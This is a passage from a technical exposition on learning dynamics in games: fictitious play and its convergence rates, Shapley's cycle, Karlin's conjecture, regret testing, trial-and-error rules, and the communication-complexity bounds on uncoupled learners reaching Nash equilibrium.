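This is what row i would have earned against all the rival's actions so far. Moon (2026) points out in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that a player only has to track these totals. Full feedback would therefore work just as well as seeing the rival's actions. Hedge becomes fictitious play as its learning rate η goes to infinity, because all the probability then goes to the action with the highest total. A player who doesn't know its payoff function has to estimate it first, and joint-action learners in reinforcement learning combine such estimates with the same counts of the rival's actions.

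### Ten rounds of matching pennies

In matching pennies, the row player wants to match and the column player wants to differ. Suppose both use fictitious play and show heads whenever the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. Each record gives the number of heads and then the number of tails before the round.

| Round | Column player's record | Row player shows | Row player's record | Column player shows |
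|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | heads | 0–0 | heads |
| 2 | 1–0 | heads | 1–0 | tails |
| 3 | 1–1 | heads | 2–0 | tails |
| 4 | 1–2 | tails | 3–0 | tails |
| 5 | 1–3 | tails | 3–1 | tails |
| 6 | 1–4 | tails | 3–2 | tails |
| 7 | 1–5 | tails | 3–3 | heads |
| 8 | 2–5 | tails | 3–4 | heads |
| 9 | 3–5 | tails | 3–5 | heads |
| 10 | 4–5 | tails | 3–6 | heads |

Play passes through the same four pairs in the same order as when players best-respond to the rival's last action, but each run is one round longer than the last: one round of (heads, heads), two of (heads, tails), three of (tails, tails), four of (tails, heads), then five of (heads, heads). After k runs the players have played k(k + 1)/2 rounds, so round t falls in a run of length about √(2t). The imbalances in the two records also add up to about √(2t), so the exploitability gap of the average strategies is about √(2/t). It is 0.4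 after 10 rounds and 0.14 after 100.

Each run makes up a smaller share of the history than the one before, and both frequencies settle at one half. The players use pure strategies in every round, so the gap for those strategies stays at 2.

### Where the frequencies settle

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the gap of the average strategies goes to zero in every two-player zero-sum game. Her proof is by induction on the number of actions. She assumes that in every smaller game, made by deleting rows or columns, the gap falls below ε/2 within t* rounds. She then divides the play of the full game into blocks of t* rounds and tracks the gap multiplied by the number of rounds so far.

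- If some action is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, and the product grows by less than ε/2 per round.
- If every action is a best response at some point in the block, all the actions' totals must end the block close together. The product is then at most 4a·t*, where a is the largest payoff in absolute size.

Putting these together, the gap is below ε after 8a·t*/ε rounds.

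Each additional action multiplies the waiting time by roughly 8a/ε. Shapiro showed in 1958 that the resulting convergence rate is of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a game with m rows and n columns. The rate is t^(−1/2) when each player has two actions, as in matching pennies, but t^(−1/18) when each has ten, so reaching a gap of 0.1 could take 10^18 rounds, ignoring constants.

If a game has many equilibria, the frequencies approach the set of equilibria but may not settle on any one of them. In Moon's example, the row player gets (1, 0, 1/4) from its first row and (0, 1, 1/4) from its second. Any mix that puts between 1/4 and 3/4 on the first row is an equilibrium strategy for the row player. Moon's theorem implies that the row player's frequencies, starting from an empty record, never converge to any one of these mixes, however the row player breaks ties. This doesn't matter to someone who only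 cares about the gap.

Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that the frequencies also converge to a Nash equilibrium in potential games with any number of players. Moon's survey of earlier results also lists convergence for games in which one player has two actions, provided the payoffs aren't degenerate.

### Shapley's cycle

Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave a game in which each player chooses 1, 2 or 3 and fictitious play fails. One player, here called the copier, wants to match the other player's number. The other player, the leader, wants to choose the number after the copier's, with 1 following 3. The table gives the copier's payoff first, then the leader's.

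| | Leader plays 1 | Leader plays 2 | Leader plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Copier plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Copier plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time. Suppose they start at (1, 1), with the copier's number listed first. The leader soon moves on to 2. The copier keeps playing 1 until the leader has played 2 more often than 1, and then switches to 2. Play goes (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1).

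So far this looks like matching pennies, but the runs grow much faster. In the long run each is about 1.466 times as long as the one before (the root of θ³ − θ² = 1), so runs become almost ten times as long over a full cycle of six. When a run ends, it makes up about 32% of all the rounds played, however long the game has lasted, so the frequencies keep swinging around the equilibrium and never get close to it.

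Shapley showed that the cycle doesn't depend on tie-breaking or on the exact payoffs, and that it survives if the players move in turn. The starting point does matter, though. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran fictitious play from random mixed strategies in a representative game of this family, and it converged about a third of the time. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, varied a parameter in the payoffs and found that the regular cycle breaks down at a critical value, before play becomes chaotic.

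In every round of the cycle exactly one player earns 1, so together they earn more than the 2/3 they would average at equilibrium. But they don't learn the equilibrium, even though each knows their own payoffs and sees everything the other does.

### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's rate looked far too pessimistic to people who ran the method. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at the order t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of this conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game both players pick a number from 1 to n, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers agree. The gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), but only if an adversary breaks every tie to slow the players down.

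Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) that Karlin's conjectured rate holds in the same game, and in similar games, if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) established the rate for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors when both players start and break ties in the same way.

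Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a ten-action game with no ties after the first round in which the gap shrinks only at the order t^(−1/3). The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play moves from one to the next. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the product of the gap and the number of rounds grows like √t, which is fastest at the start. Wang linked the copies so that this fast early growth restarts with every visit to a copy. The kth visit lasts about k² rounds and adds about k to the product. After k visits, the players have played about k³ rounds and the product is about k², so the gap is of order 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

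*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) constructs, for every whole number k from 2 up, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks at exactly the order t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. The game for k + 1 adds 2k + 3 actions per player to the game for k, and most of these reset the scores so that play can repeat its slow stretches. No single exponent therefore gives a guaranteed rate for all zero-sum games. A computer has checked the proof in Lean. It is still unknown how slow fictitious play can get for a given number of actions, or which games have Karlin's rate.

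With k = 8 the game has 76 actions, and reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. Two Exp3 players, who never see each other's actions and don't know their payoffs in advance, need only about 100 times as many rounds to reduce their guaranteed gap tenfold, apart from logarithms. In the long run, they get close to equilibrium on average much sooner than two players using fictitious play, who see every action. Seeing the rival's actions gives a player more data, but the speed of learning depends on how the rule uses it.

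### Slow climbs in potential games

Fictitious play can take extremely long to reach equilibrium even in potential games, where all players are in effect trying to increase the same function. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a family of two-player games with identical payoffs. This is the four-action version.

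| Payoff to both players | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start at row 4 and column 1, where they earn 1. From there the payoffs form a spiral in which one player can always gain by moving to the next number. But a fictitious player compares total payoffs over the whole history. While the players earn 3, for example, the row player would earn 4 by switching to row 3, so row 3 catches up with row 1 by only 1 per round and has to make up row 1's whole lead.

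If players break ties by keeping their current action, they spend 1 round earning 1, 2 rounds earning 2, then 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds on the next four steps. They first earn 7 in round 1,026. In the six-action version, the same calculation gives about 4.7 million rounds before they find the best pair. Players choosing at random would play that pair about once in 36 rounds, though they would also have to recognise it and stay there. Panageas and colleagues prove that with n actions the number of rounds is at least of order 4^n·((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

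Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that, with n players who have two actions each, fictitious play can take doubly exponential time to reach a Nash equilibrium, on the order of 2 raised to a multiple of 2^n. They also showed that Hedge can take exponentially long to reach one in two-player potential games, even though its regret is low. Gradient descent, which adjusts the current strategy instead of recomputing it from lifetime totals, avoids this slowdown when the required precision is moderate.

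### Counting the last round twice

In zero-sum games, a small change to fictitious play can make it much faster. Optimistic fictitious play counts the rival's most recent action twice, just as Optimistic Hedge counts the most recent payoffs twice. In matching pennies, with the same start and tie-breaking as in the table of ten rounds, play goes through the same four pairs, but each lasts only one round. The imbalances in the two records never add up to more than 2, so the gap of average play after t rounds is at most 2/t. After 1,000 rounds the gap is at most 0.002, compared with about 0.045 for ordinary fictitious play.

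Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, proved that under optimistic fictitious play the players' combined regret stays below a constant in every two-by-two zero-sum game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, however ties are broken. For larger games there is only experimental evidence. In 10,000-round runs on games with 15 actions per player, the regret also stayed flat, while that of ordinary fictitious play grew roughly like √T, where T is the number of rounds. When players use ordinary fictitious play but move in turn, their regret in matching pennies still grows at least as fast as √T from nearly all starting points.

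In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) get a gap of order 1/T in another way, with a constant that depends on the game. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest best response a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the average. They instead choose the weight that minimizes the gap, subject to a small minimum weight that keeps the process from getting stuck. This is a method for computing an equilibrium rather than a way to play, because setting the weight requires knowing both players' strategies.

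### Losing every round

The fast rates of the optimistic rule hold only when both players follow it. A rival who knows the rule can make a fictitious player, optimistic or not, lose every round, because the rival can work out the player's next action from the same record. In matching pennies, for example, a fictitious player who wants to match might show heads whenever the record is tied. In round 1 the player shows heads and the rival shows tails. The record now has more tails, so the player shows tails and the rival shows heads. That ties the record again, and the cycle repeats. The player loses every round, while either fixed action would have broken even over an even number of rounds T, so the player's external regret is T.

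Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, note that the same trick defeats any deterministic rule. A player who wants low regret against every opponent must sometimes randomise. A fictitious player's regret can't exceed the number of times it switches actions multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The hostile rival makes it switch every round, but two fictitious players in matching pennies avoid the problem because they switch only about √(2T) times in T rounds.

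The repair is to soften the best response. In the rule that Fudenberg and Levine analysed in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (1995), the player chooses action i with probability proportional to

exp(κ·u(i)),

where u(i) is the average payoff of action i against the rival's recorded frequencies and κ (kappa) controls how sharply the player responds. A very large κ gives back fictitious play, and κ = 0 gives purely random choice. With κ = 3 and a record of one heads and two tails, a player who wants to match shows tails 88% of the time. When the record is even, it tosses a fair coin. If the rival always shows the side that the player is less likely to choose, the player's expected loss over the first 1,000 rounds is about 10, instead of 1,000.

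Since u(i) is the action's total divided by t, smoothed fictitious play is Hedge with a learning rate of κ/t. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a regret bound that Anagnostides and colleagues restate then gives

regret ≤ T·(ln K)/κ + κ·(1 + ln T).

In the long run, regret per round is at most (ln K)/κ, which is 0.07 for two actions and κ = 10. To eliminate this remainder, the player has to let κ grow so that the smoothing fades over time, as in *Consistency of Vanishingly Smooth Fictitious Play*. If κ grows like √t, the learning rate is of order 1/√t and total regret is of order √T, as with ordinary Hedge.

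Smoothing also makes the strategies in use settle whenever the frequencies do, because the player's probabilities change only gradually with the record. For fixed κ, they settle at a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's mix is a softened best response to the other's. According to *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026), this happens in the same classes of games in which fictitious play converges, which still leaves out many games.

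Low regret is a modest standard, though. If a rival alternates between heads and tails, the record stays even and a smoothed fictitious player wins about half the time. Fudenberg and Levine therefore proposed sorting the record into categories, such as rounds that followed heads and rounds that followed tails, and running smoothed fictitious play separately in each. There can't be too many categories, because each needs its own data. Two are enough against the alternating rival, who always shows tails after heads and heads after tails. A player who sorts the record this way soon wins nearly every round, using the same record as the player who didn't sort it.

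## Which equilibria each kind of learner can reach at all

Players who keep their regret low approach correlated equilibria, and in zero-sum games their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Finding a rule that brings players to a Nash equilibrium in every game is harder. Some rules do this and others provably can't, depending partly on what the players observe, but also on how much they remember and whether they ever act at random.

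### Smooth rules without memory

Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem concerns uncoupled rules in the older sense, under which a player may respond to the others' strategies but not to their payoffs. Time is continuous, and player i adjusts its mixed strategy x_i at the rate

dx_i/dt = F_i(x_1, …, x_N; u_i),

where u_i is its own payoff function. The functions F_i are smooth. They involve no randomness and no record of past play, and nothing obliges a player to move towards higher payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell considered games with a single Nash equilibrium and asked for a rule that converges to it from every starting point, with small disturbances near the equilibrium dying out. No such rule exists, even for a small family of games that differ only slightly in their payoffs.

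One of their two proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player earns 1 for differing and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Suppose some rule of this form always worked. If player 3's payoff for showing heads against player 1's tails rises from 1 to 1.1, players 2 and 3 still toss fair coins in the new equilibrium, but player 1 shows heads with probability 1.1/2.1 (about 0.524), which keeps player 3 indifferent. The rule must keep player 1 at that probability when the other two toss fair coins. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and its adjustment can depend on nothing else about the game, so the rule must also keep it at 0.524 in the original game. The same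 argument applies to any probability close to one half, so player 1 never corrects a small error of its own when the other two toss fair coins. By symmetry, neither do players 2 and 3.

This rules out stability. A matrix records how each player's adjustment responds to a small change in each player's strategy. Its diagonal entries, which record each player's response to its own strategy, are all zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Small disturbances would die out only if all the eigenvalues had negative real parts, which would make their sum negative.

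Earlier failures, such as Shapley's cycle, involved players who try to improve their payoffs in some way. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof doesn't assume that players do this, so the obstacle is their limited knowledge of each other. Some smooth rules do converge in two-player zero-sum and potential games, where a player's own payoff function reveals the other's. The information allowed in the theorem is enough for players to stay at an equilibrium, since each can check that it is best-responding, but not enough to lead them to one.

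### Two rounds of recall

No player can recognise an equilibrium alone, since each can check only its own action. Players who choose at random until they reach an equilibrium therefore can't tell on their own when to stop. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, worked out how much players have to remember to solve this problem. Their players move in rounds, see every action, know their own payoff functions and may randomise, but their rule for choosing actions can't depend on the date.

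One round of recall is not enough, as this game shows. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure-strategy equilibrium is (C, C). In every other cell, exactly one player is best-responding. That player can't move, because it doesn't know the other player's payoffs, which could make the current cell the only equilibrium, and moving would then be a mistake. So only one player can move at a time. If neither is playing C, at most one can switch to it. If one is already playing C, the other is always the one best-responding, so it can't move. Players who don't start at (C, C) therefore never reach it.

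If players remember the last two rounds, the following rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has such an equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

1. If all players repeated their actions in the last two rounds, and the player's own action was a best response to the others', it plays that action again.
2. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random.

The repetition is a signal that everyone can see. When it occurs, each player tests its own action, and any player whose action fails breaks the pattern. If no action fails, the players are at an equilibrium and stay there permanently. From any other situation, they have some chance of reaching an equilibrium within three rounds, so they eventually do. In the game above, this takes about a hundred rounds on average.

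The extra round of recall isn't always necessary. In two-player games where every action has a unique best response, players who remember one round can repeat their action if it was a best response and randomise otherwise. With three players, one round of recall is again insufficient, even if best responses are unique.

Many games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium, and the two-round rule never stops searching in them. To reach mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell replaced single actions with blocks of K rounds. The players act at random until they play the same block twice in a row. Each player then checks whether the frequencies of its own actions in the block are nearly a best response to the others' frequencies, and if so keeps repeating the block. The players' individual long-run frequencies settle at an ε-equilibrium. A refinement adds random delays so that the players'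 actions also become independent of each other.

Players need a different kind of memory if the probabilities with which they choose actions are to settle, and not just the frequencies of those actions. Suppose players look only at the last R rounds, and their game has a single equilibrium, in which everyone mixes. Sooner or later, by chance, they play the same joint action R times in a row. A player who is best-responding in that joint action could have seen the same history in another game, where the others always prefer the actions they played and this player should repeat its own with near certainty. Its own payoffs are the same in both games, so it must behave the same way in both, and that behavior is wrong in one of them. Players can avoid this problem if they have a fixed amount of memory that they can write to. Once a repeated block of play has passed everyone's test, each player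 records its own frequencies from that block and mixes according to them from then on, ignoring later coincidences.

All these rules depend on wide random search. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that even the mild requirement that a player never choose the action that currently looks worst would rule out convergence in Jordan's game. Each player in that game has only two actions, so the requirement would force every player to best-respond in every round, and play would cycle.

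### Regret testing with hats and telephone calls

A player who sees only its own payoffs can't notice when the others repeat their actions. It can still test its own strategy by experimenting, as in Foster and Young's regret testing. In their description, the player keeps a shelf of hats, each holding h tickets labeled with actions. There is one hat for every way of dividing the tickets among the actions, so with two actions and ten tickets there are eleven hats.

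1. A day consists of s rounds, where s is large. In each round the player draws a ticket from its current hat, takes that action and puts the ticket back.
2. Now and then the telephone rings, with a small probability λ (lambda) in each round. During a call the player ignores the hat and picks an action uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the day, the player works out its average payoff when it was not on the phone. For each action, it also works out the average payoff from the calls in which it chose that action.
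4. If some action did better during the calls than the hat did, by more than a tolerance τ (tau), the player takes a new hat at random. Every hat has some chance of coming up. Otherwise it keeps its hat for the next day.

Suppose two players use this rule in matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The row player, who wants to match, has seven heads tickets out of ten in its hat, and the column player has eight. Calls are rare enough to ignore in the averages. The row player averages about 0.62 with its hat but about 0.8 when it shows heads during a call. The column player averages 0.38 with its hat and 0.7 when it shows tails during a call. Both gains exceed the tolerance of 0.1, so both players change hats. If each is equally likely to draw any of the eleven possible hats, the chance that both draw the one with five heads and five tails is 1 in 121. No action then does better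 on average than the hat, so only an unlucky day can make either player change again.

The theorem for two players doesn't follow from this picture alone. The players don't know when they have arrived at an equilibrium, so a run of bad luck can drive them off it again. They also have to arrive together, and one may change hats while the other stays put. Foster and Young compared the chance of leaving with the chance of arriving. Near an equilibrium, the chance that anyone changes hats at the end of a day shrinks exponentially with the length of the day. From anywhere else, the players have some chance of reaching an equilibrium within two days, and a longer day doesn't reduce it. With long enough days, therefore, they spend nearly all their time near equilibrium. (Games in which a player has an action that is best whatever the rival does need a separate argument.)

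No fixed setting of the rule is guaranteed to work in every game. The proof excludes games in which a player has a strategy that is nearly, but not quite, best against everything the opponent might do, because a tolerant player may be too slow to abandon it. If players gradually tighten their settings, as Foster and Young proposed, their strategies converge in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player game.

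Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (2004), extended the method to almost all games with any number of players. In their version, even a satisfied player occasionally draws a new strategy. Play goes through a series of stages, each with longer days and smaller tolerances than the last. At the start of each stage, players search only near their last strategy, unless their regret is large. Their strategies then converge with probability one to a single Nash equilibrium. The stages and the record that players need both grow without limit, so this doesn't contradict the result about finite recall. Germano and Lugosi first proved their theorems for players who see each other's actions, then showed that players who experiment, as in Foster and Young's telephone calls, don't need to see them.

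Their players do have to coordinate their timing, starting and ending their days together and tightening their settings on the same schedule. Talebi conjectures that the method would fail if some players were at a later stage than others.

### Trial and error

Regret testing needs long days because each player estimates averages. If payoffs are exact and the game has a pure equilibrium, a player can react to single rounds instead. *Learning by trial and error* (Young, 2009) gives a rule in which each player keeps a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods.

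- A content player repeats its benchmark action, but with a small probability ε it tries another. If the trial pays more than the benchmark, the player adopts the new action and payoff. If the benchmark action itself pays less than it used to, the player becomes watchful, and if it pays more, hopeful.
- A watchful player repeats its benchmark action once more. If the payoff is still too low, it becomes discontent. If the old payoff is back, it is content again.
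- A hopeful player also waits a round. If the payoff is still higher, the player raises its benchmark and becomes content.
- A discontent player picks actions at random. It settles on one with a probability that increases with what the action pays and decreases with the old benchmark.

In the three-by-three game above, suppose both players are at (C, C) and the row player tries A. It earns 1, the same as before, so it goes back to C. The column player earns 0 for that round and becomes watchful, but its payoff then recovers and it is content again. To make the column player discontent, the row player would have to experiment twice in a row, which has a probability of order ε². Away from equilibrium, a single experiment can set off a change. At (A, A), for example, the column player gains by trying B and keeps playing it, and the row player soon becomes discontent. The row player's random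 moves can then make the column player discontent too, and once both are choosing at random they may reach (C, C).

Young proved that, if ε is small enough, the players are at a pure equilibrium in at least a share 1 − ε of all rounds, provided the game has a pure equilibrium and is interdependent. A game is interdependent if every group of players can affect the payoff of at least one player outside the group. Without this condition, discontent might not spread to everyone who has to move. Almost all games are interdependent, and Talebi notes that two-player games don't need the condition.

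When a game has several pure equilibria, how readily discontent players accept an action influences which equilibrium they end up at. Talebi simulated a two-player game with two pure equilibria and varied the formula for accepting an action. Players spent 47% of the time at one of the equilibria with one formula, 72% with another and about 13% with a third. Pradelski and Young later designed a version of the learning rule that favours the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

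A simpler rule works in weakly acyclic games. In these games, from every joint action, some sequence of moves by one player at a time leads to a pure equilibrium, and each move raises the payoff of the player who makes it. Potential games are weakly acyclic. *Payoff-based dynamics for multi-player weakly acyclic games*, by Marden, Young, Arslan and Shamma, studies players who usually repeat their current action but occasionally try another, and keep the new one if it pays more. According to Young's lecture slides, published by Brookings (2016), players who experiment at a small enough rate ε are at a Nash equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time.

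The three-by-three game isn't weakly acyclic. From (A, A), the only improving moves lead to (A, B), then (B, B), then (B, A), and then back to (A, A), so players who accept only improvements can repeat this cycle without ever reaching (C, C). Young's discontent players escape such cycles because they sometimes accept a lower payoff.

Both rules compare payoffs from single rounds, so they need payoffs without noise. If payoffs varied at random, two unlucky rounds would make one of Young's players discontent at an equilibrium. Regret testing averages out such variation.

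### What a payoff-only player can't do

None of the payoff-only rules for pure equilibria keeps players at one permanently. *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) proved that no completely uncoupled rule can make play settle on a pure equilibrium with probability one in almost all the games that have one. An earlier version, Babichenko's 2010 working paper, also ruled out a weaker result for players with finite memory, that the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria goes to one. Young's rule keeps that share above 1 − ε, but for any fixed ε the share stays below one.

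Babichenko's second theorem shows that a completely uncoupled rule can make play settle at an ε-equilibrium with probability one. Experimentation explains the difference from the first theorem. A payoff-only player can't be sure that its other actions are still worse, so it has to keep trying them. Each trial takes the players away from a pure equilibrium, but a mixed strategy that includes a few trials can still be within ε of a best response.

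| Goal | Sees all actions and knows its own payoff function | Sees only its own payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Play settles on a pure equilibrium for good | Yes, with two rounds of recall, in every game that has one | No, not even in almost all such games |
| Play is at a pure equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time | Yes | Yes, in interdependent games and all two-player games that have one |
| Strategies in use settle at an ε-equilibrium | Yes, with finite memory but not with finite recall | Yes, in almost all games |

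The contrast in the first row is sharp, but the columns differ in two pieces of information. Hart and Mas-Colell's players see the others' actions and know their own payoff functions, while Babichenko's players do neither. The two-round rule uses both pieces of information. A player needs to see the actions to notice a repetition, and needs both the actions and its payoff function to tell whether it is best-responding.

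If payoffs are exact, then in almost all games a player can make do with either seeing the others' actions or knowing its own payoff function. An informed player, who sees the actions but doesn't know its payoff function, can record its payoff from each joint action as it comes up. It randomises whenever the test needs a payoff it hasn't recorded, and after enough rounds it can follow the two-round rule. A player who knows its payoff function but can't see the actions can infer them from its payoffs, since in almost every game each joint action gives it a different payoff. A payoff-only player, who has neither, can also tell joint actions apart by their payoffs. But it can't tell which payoffs from two of its own actions came up against the same actions of the others, and it never knows whether it has seen everything the others can do.

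According to Talebi, Babichenko also showed that payoff-only players can settle on a pure equilibrium in almost all games if they know how many players there are, or if each has its own number. This small hint doesn't help in the remaining games, where some payoffs are tied. In those games, with more than two players, no payoff-only rule can guarantee even a share of 1 − ε.

### How long the search takes

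These theorems guarantee that players will reach equilibrium, but the rules search for it more or less blindly. Suppose ten players have two actions each and their game has one pure equilibrium. Under the two-round rule, they must play one joint action out of 1,024 twice in a row by chance, which takes about a million rounds. The block version for mixed equilibria is worse. Even in a two-by-two game with blocks of ten rounds, random play has about a one-in-a-million chance of repeating the last block exactly, and the repeated block must also be close to an equilibrium.

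Regret testing can be slower still. Foster and Young gave explicit conditions that are sufficient, but not necessary, for their theorem to hold. For matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, these conditions require a tolerance of about 0.0002 or less, more than 54,000 tickets in each hat, and days of at least 6.6 × 10^17 rounds, which is about 21 years at a billion rounds per second. Much shorter days may work in practice, but Germano and Lugosi found that the time their basic rule needs grows like (1/ε)^C, where C is at least proportional to the total number of actions of all players.

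In games with many players, a cleverer rule can't avoid the search, even if players see each other's actions. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) showed this by building on an idea that Conitzer and Sandholm had used to study two-player games. Each player starts out knowing only its own payoff function, so to find an equilibrium the players have to pass information to each other through their actions. The number of bits they need to pass sets a minimum number of rounds, however cleverly they calculate in between.

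The argument for pure equilibria uses a game in which n players, each with two actions, are split into two equal groups. Each group has a list of joint actions of all n players. When the players choose a joint action on a group's list, everyone in that group earns 2. Otherwise, two members of the group play matching pennies against each other for 0 or 1. One of those two always wants to switch, so a joint action is a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. To find a pure equilibrium, or establish that there is none, the players must therefore find out whether the lists overlap.

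A standard theorem implies that two parties who each hold an arbitrary list of some of the 2^n joint actions may have to exchange 2^n bits to find out whether their lists share an entry. The n players reveal at most one bit each per round, so they need at least 2^n/n rounds in the worst case. That is more than 52,000 rounds for 20 players and more than 27 billion for 40. This bound is for rules without randomness, but Hart and Mansour obtained similar bounds for randomized rules.

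Players who see each other's actions can do better than blind search. If they have agreed on an order of all the joint actions, they can consider one per round and use their own actions to vote on it. One action means "I am best-responding in this joint action" and the other means "I am not". This takes 2^n rounds, or 1,024 for ten players instead of about a million. By the bound just given, no rule can improve on this by more than a factor of n.

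The difficulty also arises in random games. If a coin toss decides each player's best response to every combination of the others' actions, the expected number of bits is still of order 2^n. Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't help much either. Hart and Mansour considered games in which every sequence of improving moves ends, so players could reach a pure equilibrium just by taking turns to improve. With four actions each, the players still need to exchange on the order of 2^(n/2) bits in the worst case. All these games are weakly acyclic, so the guarantee of Marden and colleagues covers them, but play may take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium.

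For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour modified Jordan's game so that one player's equilibrium probability depends on another player's payoffs. Those payoffs have 2^(2^(n−2)) possible versions, each giving a different probability, so the first player must receive at least 2^(n−2) bits to find its equilibrium probability.

Hart and Mansour gave a procedure that finds a correlated equilibrium of these games after the players have exchanged a number of bits polynomial in n, even though the payoff tables have 2^n entries. The size of the tables alone therefore doesn't explain why finding a Nash equilibrium takes so long. In each step of the procedure, the players all calculate the same mixed strategies and announce what they would expect to earn from them. Hart and Mansour suggest that correlated equilibria may be faster to find because they are solutions to a set of linear inequalities, while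 a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a nonlinear function.

The weakness of the bound for mixed equilibria is that it depends on one player getting its probability exactly right. Hart and Mansour (journal version *How long to equilibrium?*, 2010) acknowledged that their method couldn't deal with approximate equilibria, which left open the possibility of fast rules that come close. Babichenko and Rubinstein closed most of the gap in 2017 by proving that, for a small enough constant ε, players with two actions each need to exchange exponentially many bits even if only most of them have to be within ε of a best response. A year later, Göös and Rubinstein showed that for two players with N actions each, the number of bits grows almost like N², so the players can do little better than describe a whole payoff matrix to each other.

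Players who see only their own payoffs have less information, so these bounds apply to them too and don't measure how much faster observing players learn. The bounds don't apply to two-player zero-sum games when the players know their own payoffs, because each can then calculate an equilibrium before the first round.

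## How fast actual play approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game whose payoffs nobody knows in advance, players' average play can approach equilibrium at the order t^(−1/2) whether or not they see each other's actions. The strategies they actually use in round t can also approach it at that rate if the players see each other's actions, but provably can't if the players see only their own payoffs. Neither kind of player knows the payoff matrix, so this comparison isolates the value of seeing the rival's actions.

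### Two games that look alike at equilibrium

Fiegel and colleagues used a family of two-by-two games to prove the limit for payoff-only learners. In each round, the row player either loses 1 to the column player or loses nothing, and the table gives the chance of a loss.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Here ε is a small number, positive or negative, that the players don't know. The column player's only equilibrium strategy is to play each column half the time, whatever ε is. The row player's equilibrium strategy is to play row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is about 0.515 if ε is 0.01 and 0.485 if ε is −0.01. The row player therefore has to learn the sign of ε, because any single strategy leaves an exploitability gap of at least |ε|/2 for at least one of the two signs.

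Suppose the column player plays column 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. The row player then loses with probability

- 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε if it plays row 1
- 1/2 − δ/3 if it plays row 2.

The unknown ε appears only multiplied by δ. If the column player is exactly at equilibrium, δ is zero and every round is a fair coin toss, whatever ε is and whichever row the row player chooses. A row player who sees only their own payoffs could then play forever without finding out which game they are in. If the column player is close to equilibrium but not exactly there, the row player learns, but very slowly.

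For example, if δ is 0.01 and ε is either 0.01 or −0.01, the two possible chances of losing with row 1 differ by only 0.0004. Even if the row player knew δ, it would have to play row 1 about 25 million times before each of these chances was two standard errors from their midpoint.

A row player who sees the column player's actions can sort its results by column. In one game, row 1 loses with probability 0.657 against column 1 and 0.343 against column 2. In the other game, these probabilities are 0.677 and 0.323. The differences between the games don't shrink as the column player nears equilibrium, and about 9,000 plays of row 1 are enough to tell the games apart with the same confidence. A player who sees only its own payoffs can't sort its results this way, and the differences almost cancel when the two columns are combined.

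### Where the exponent comes from

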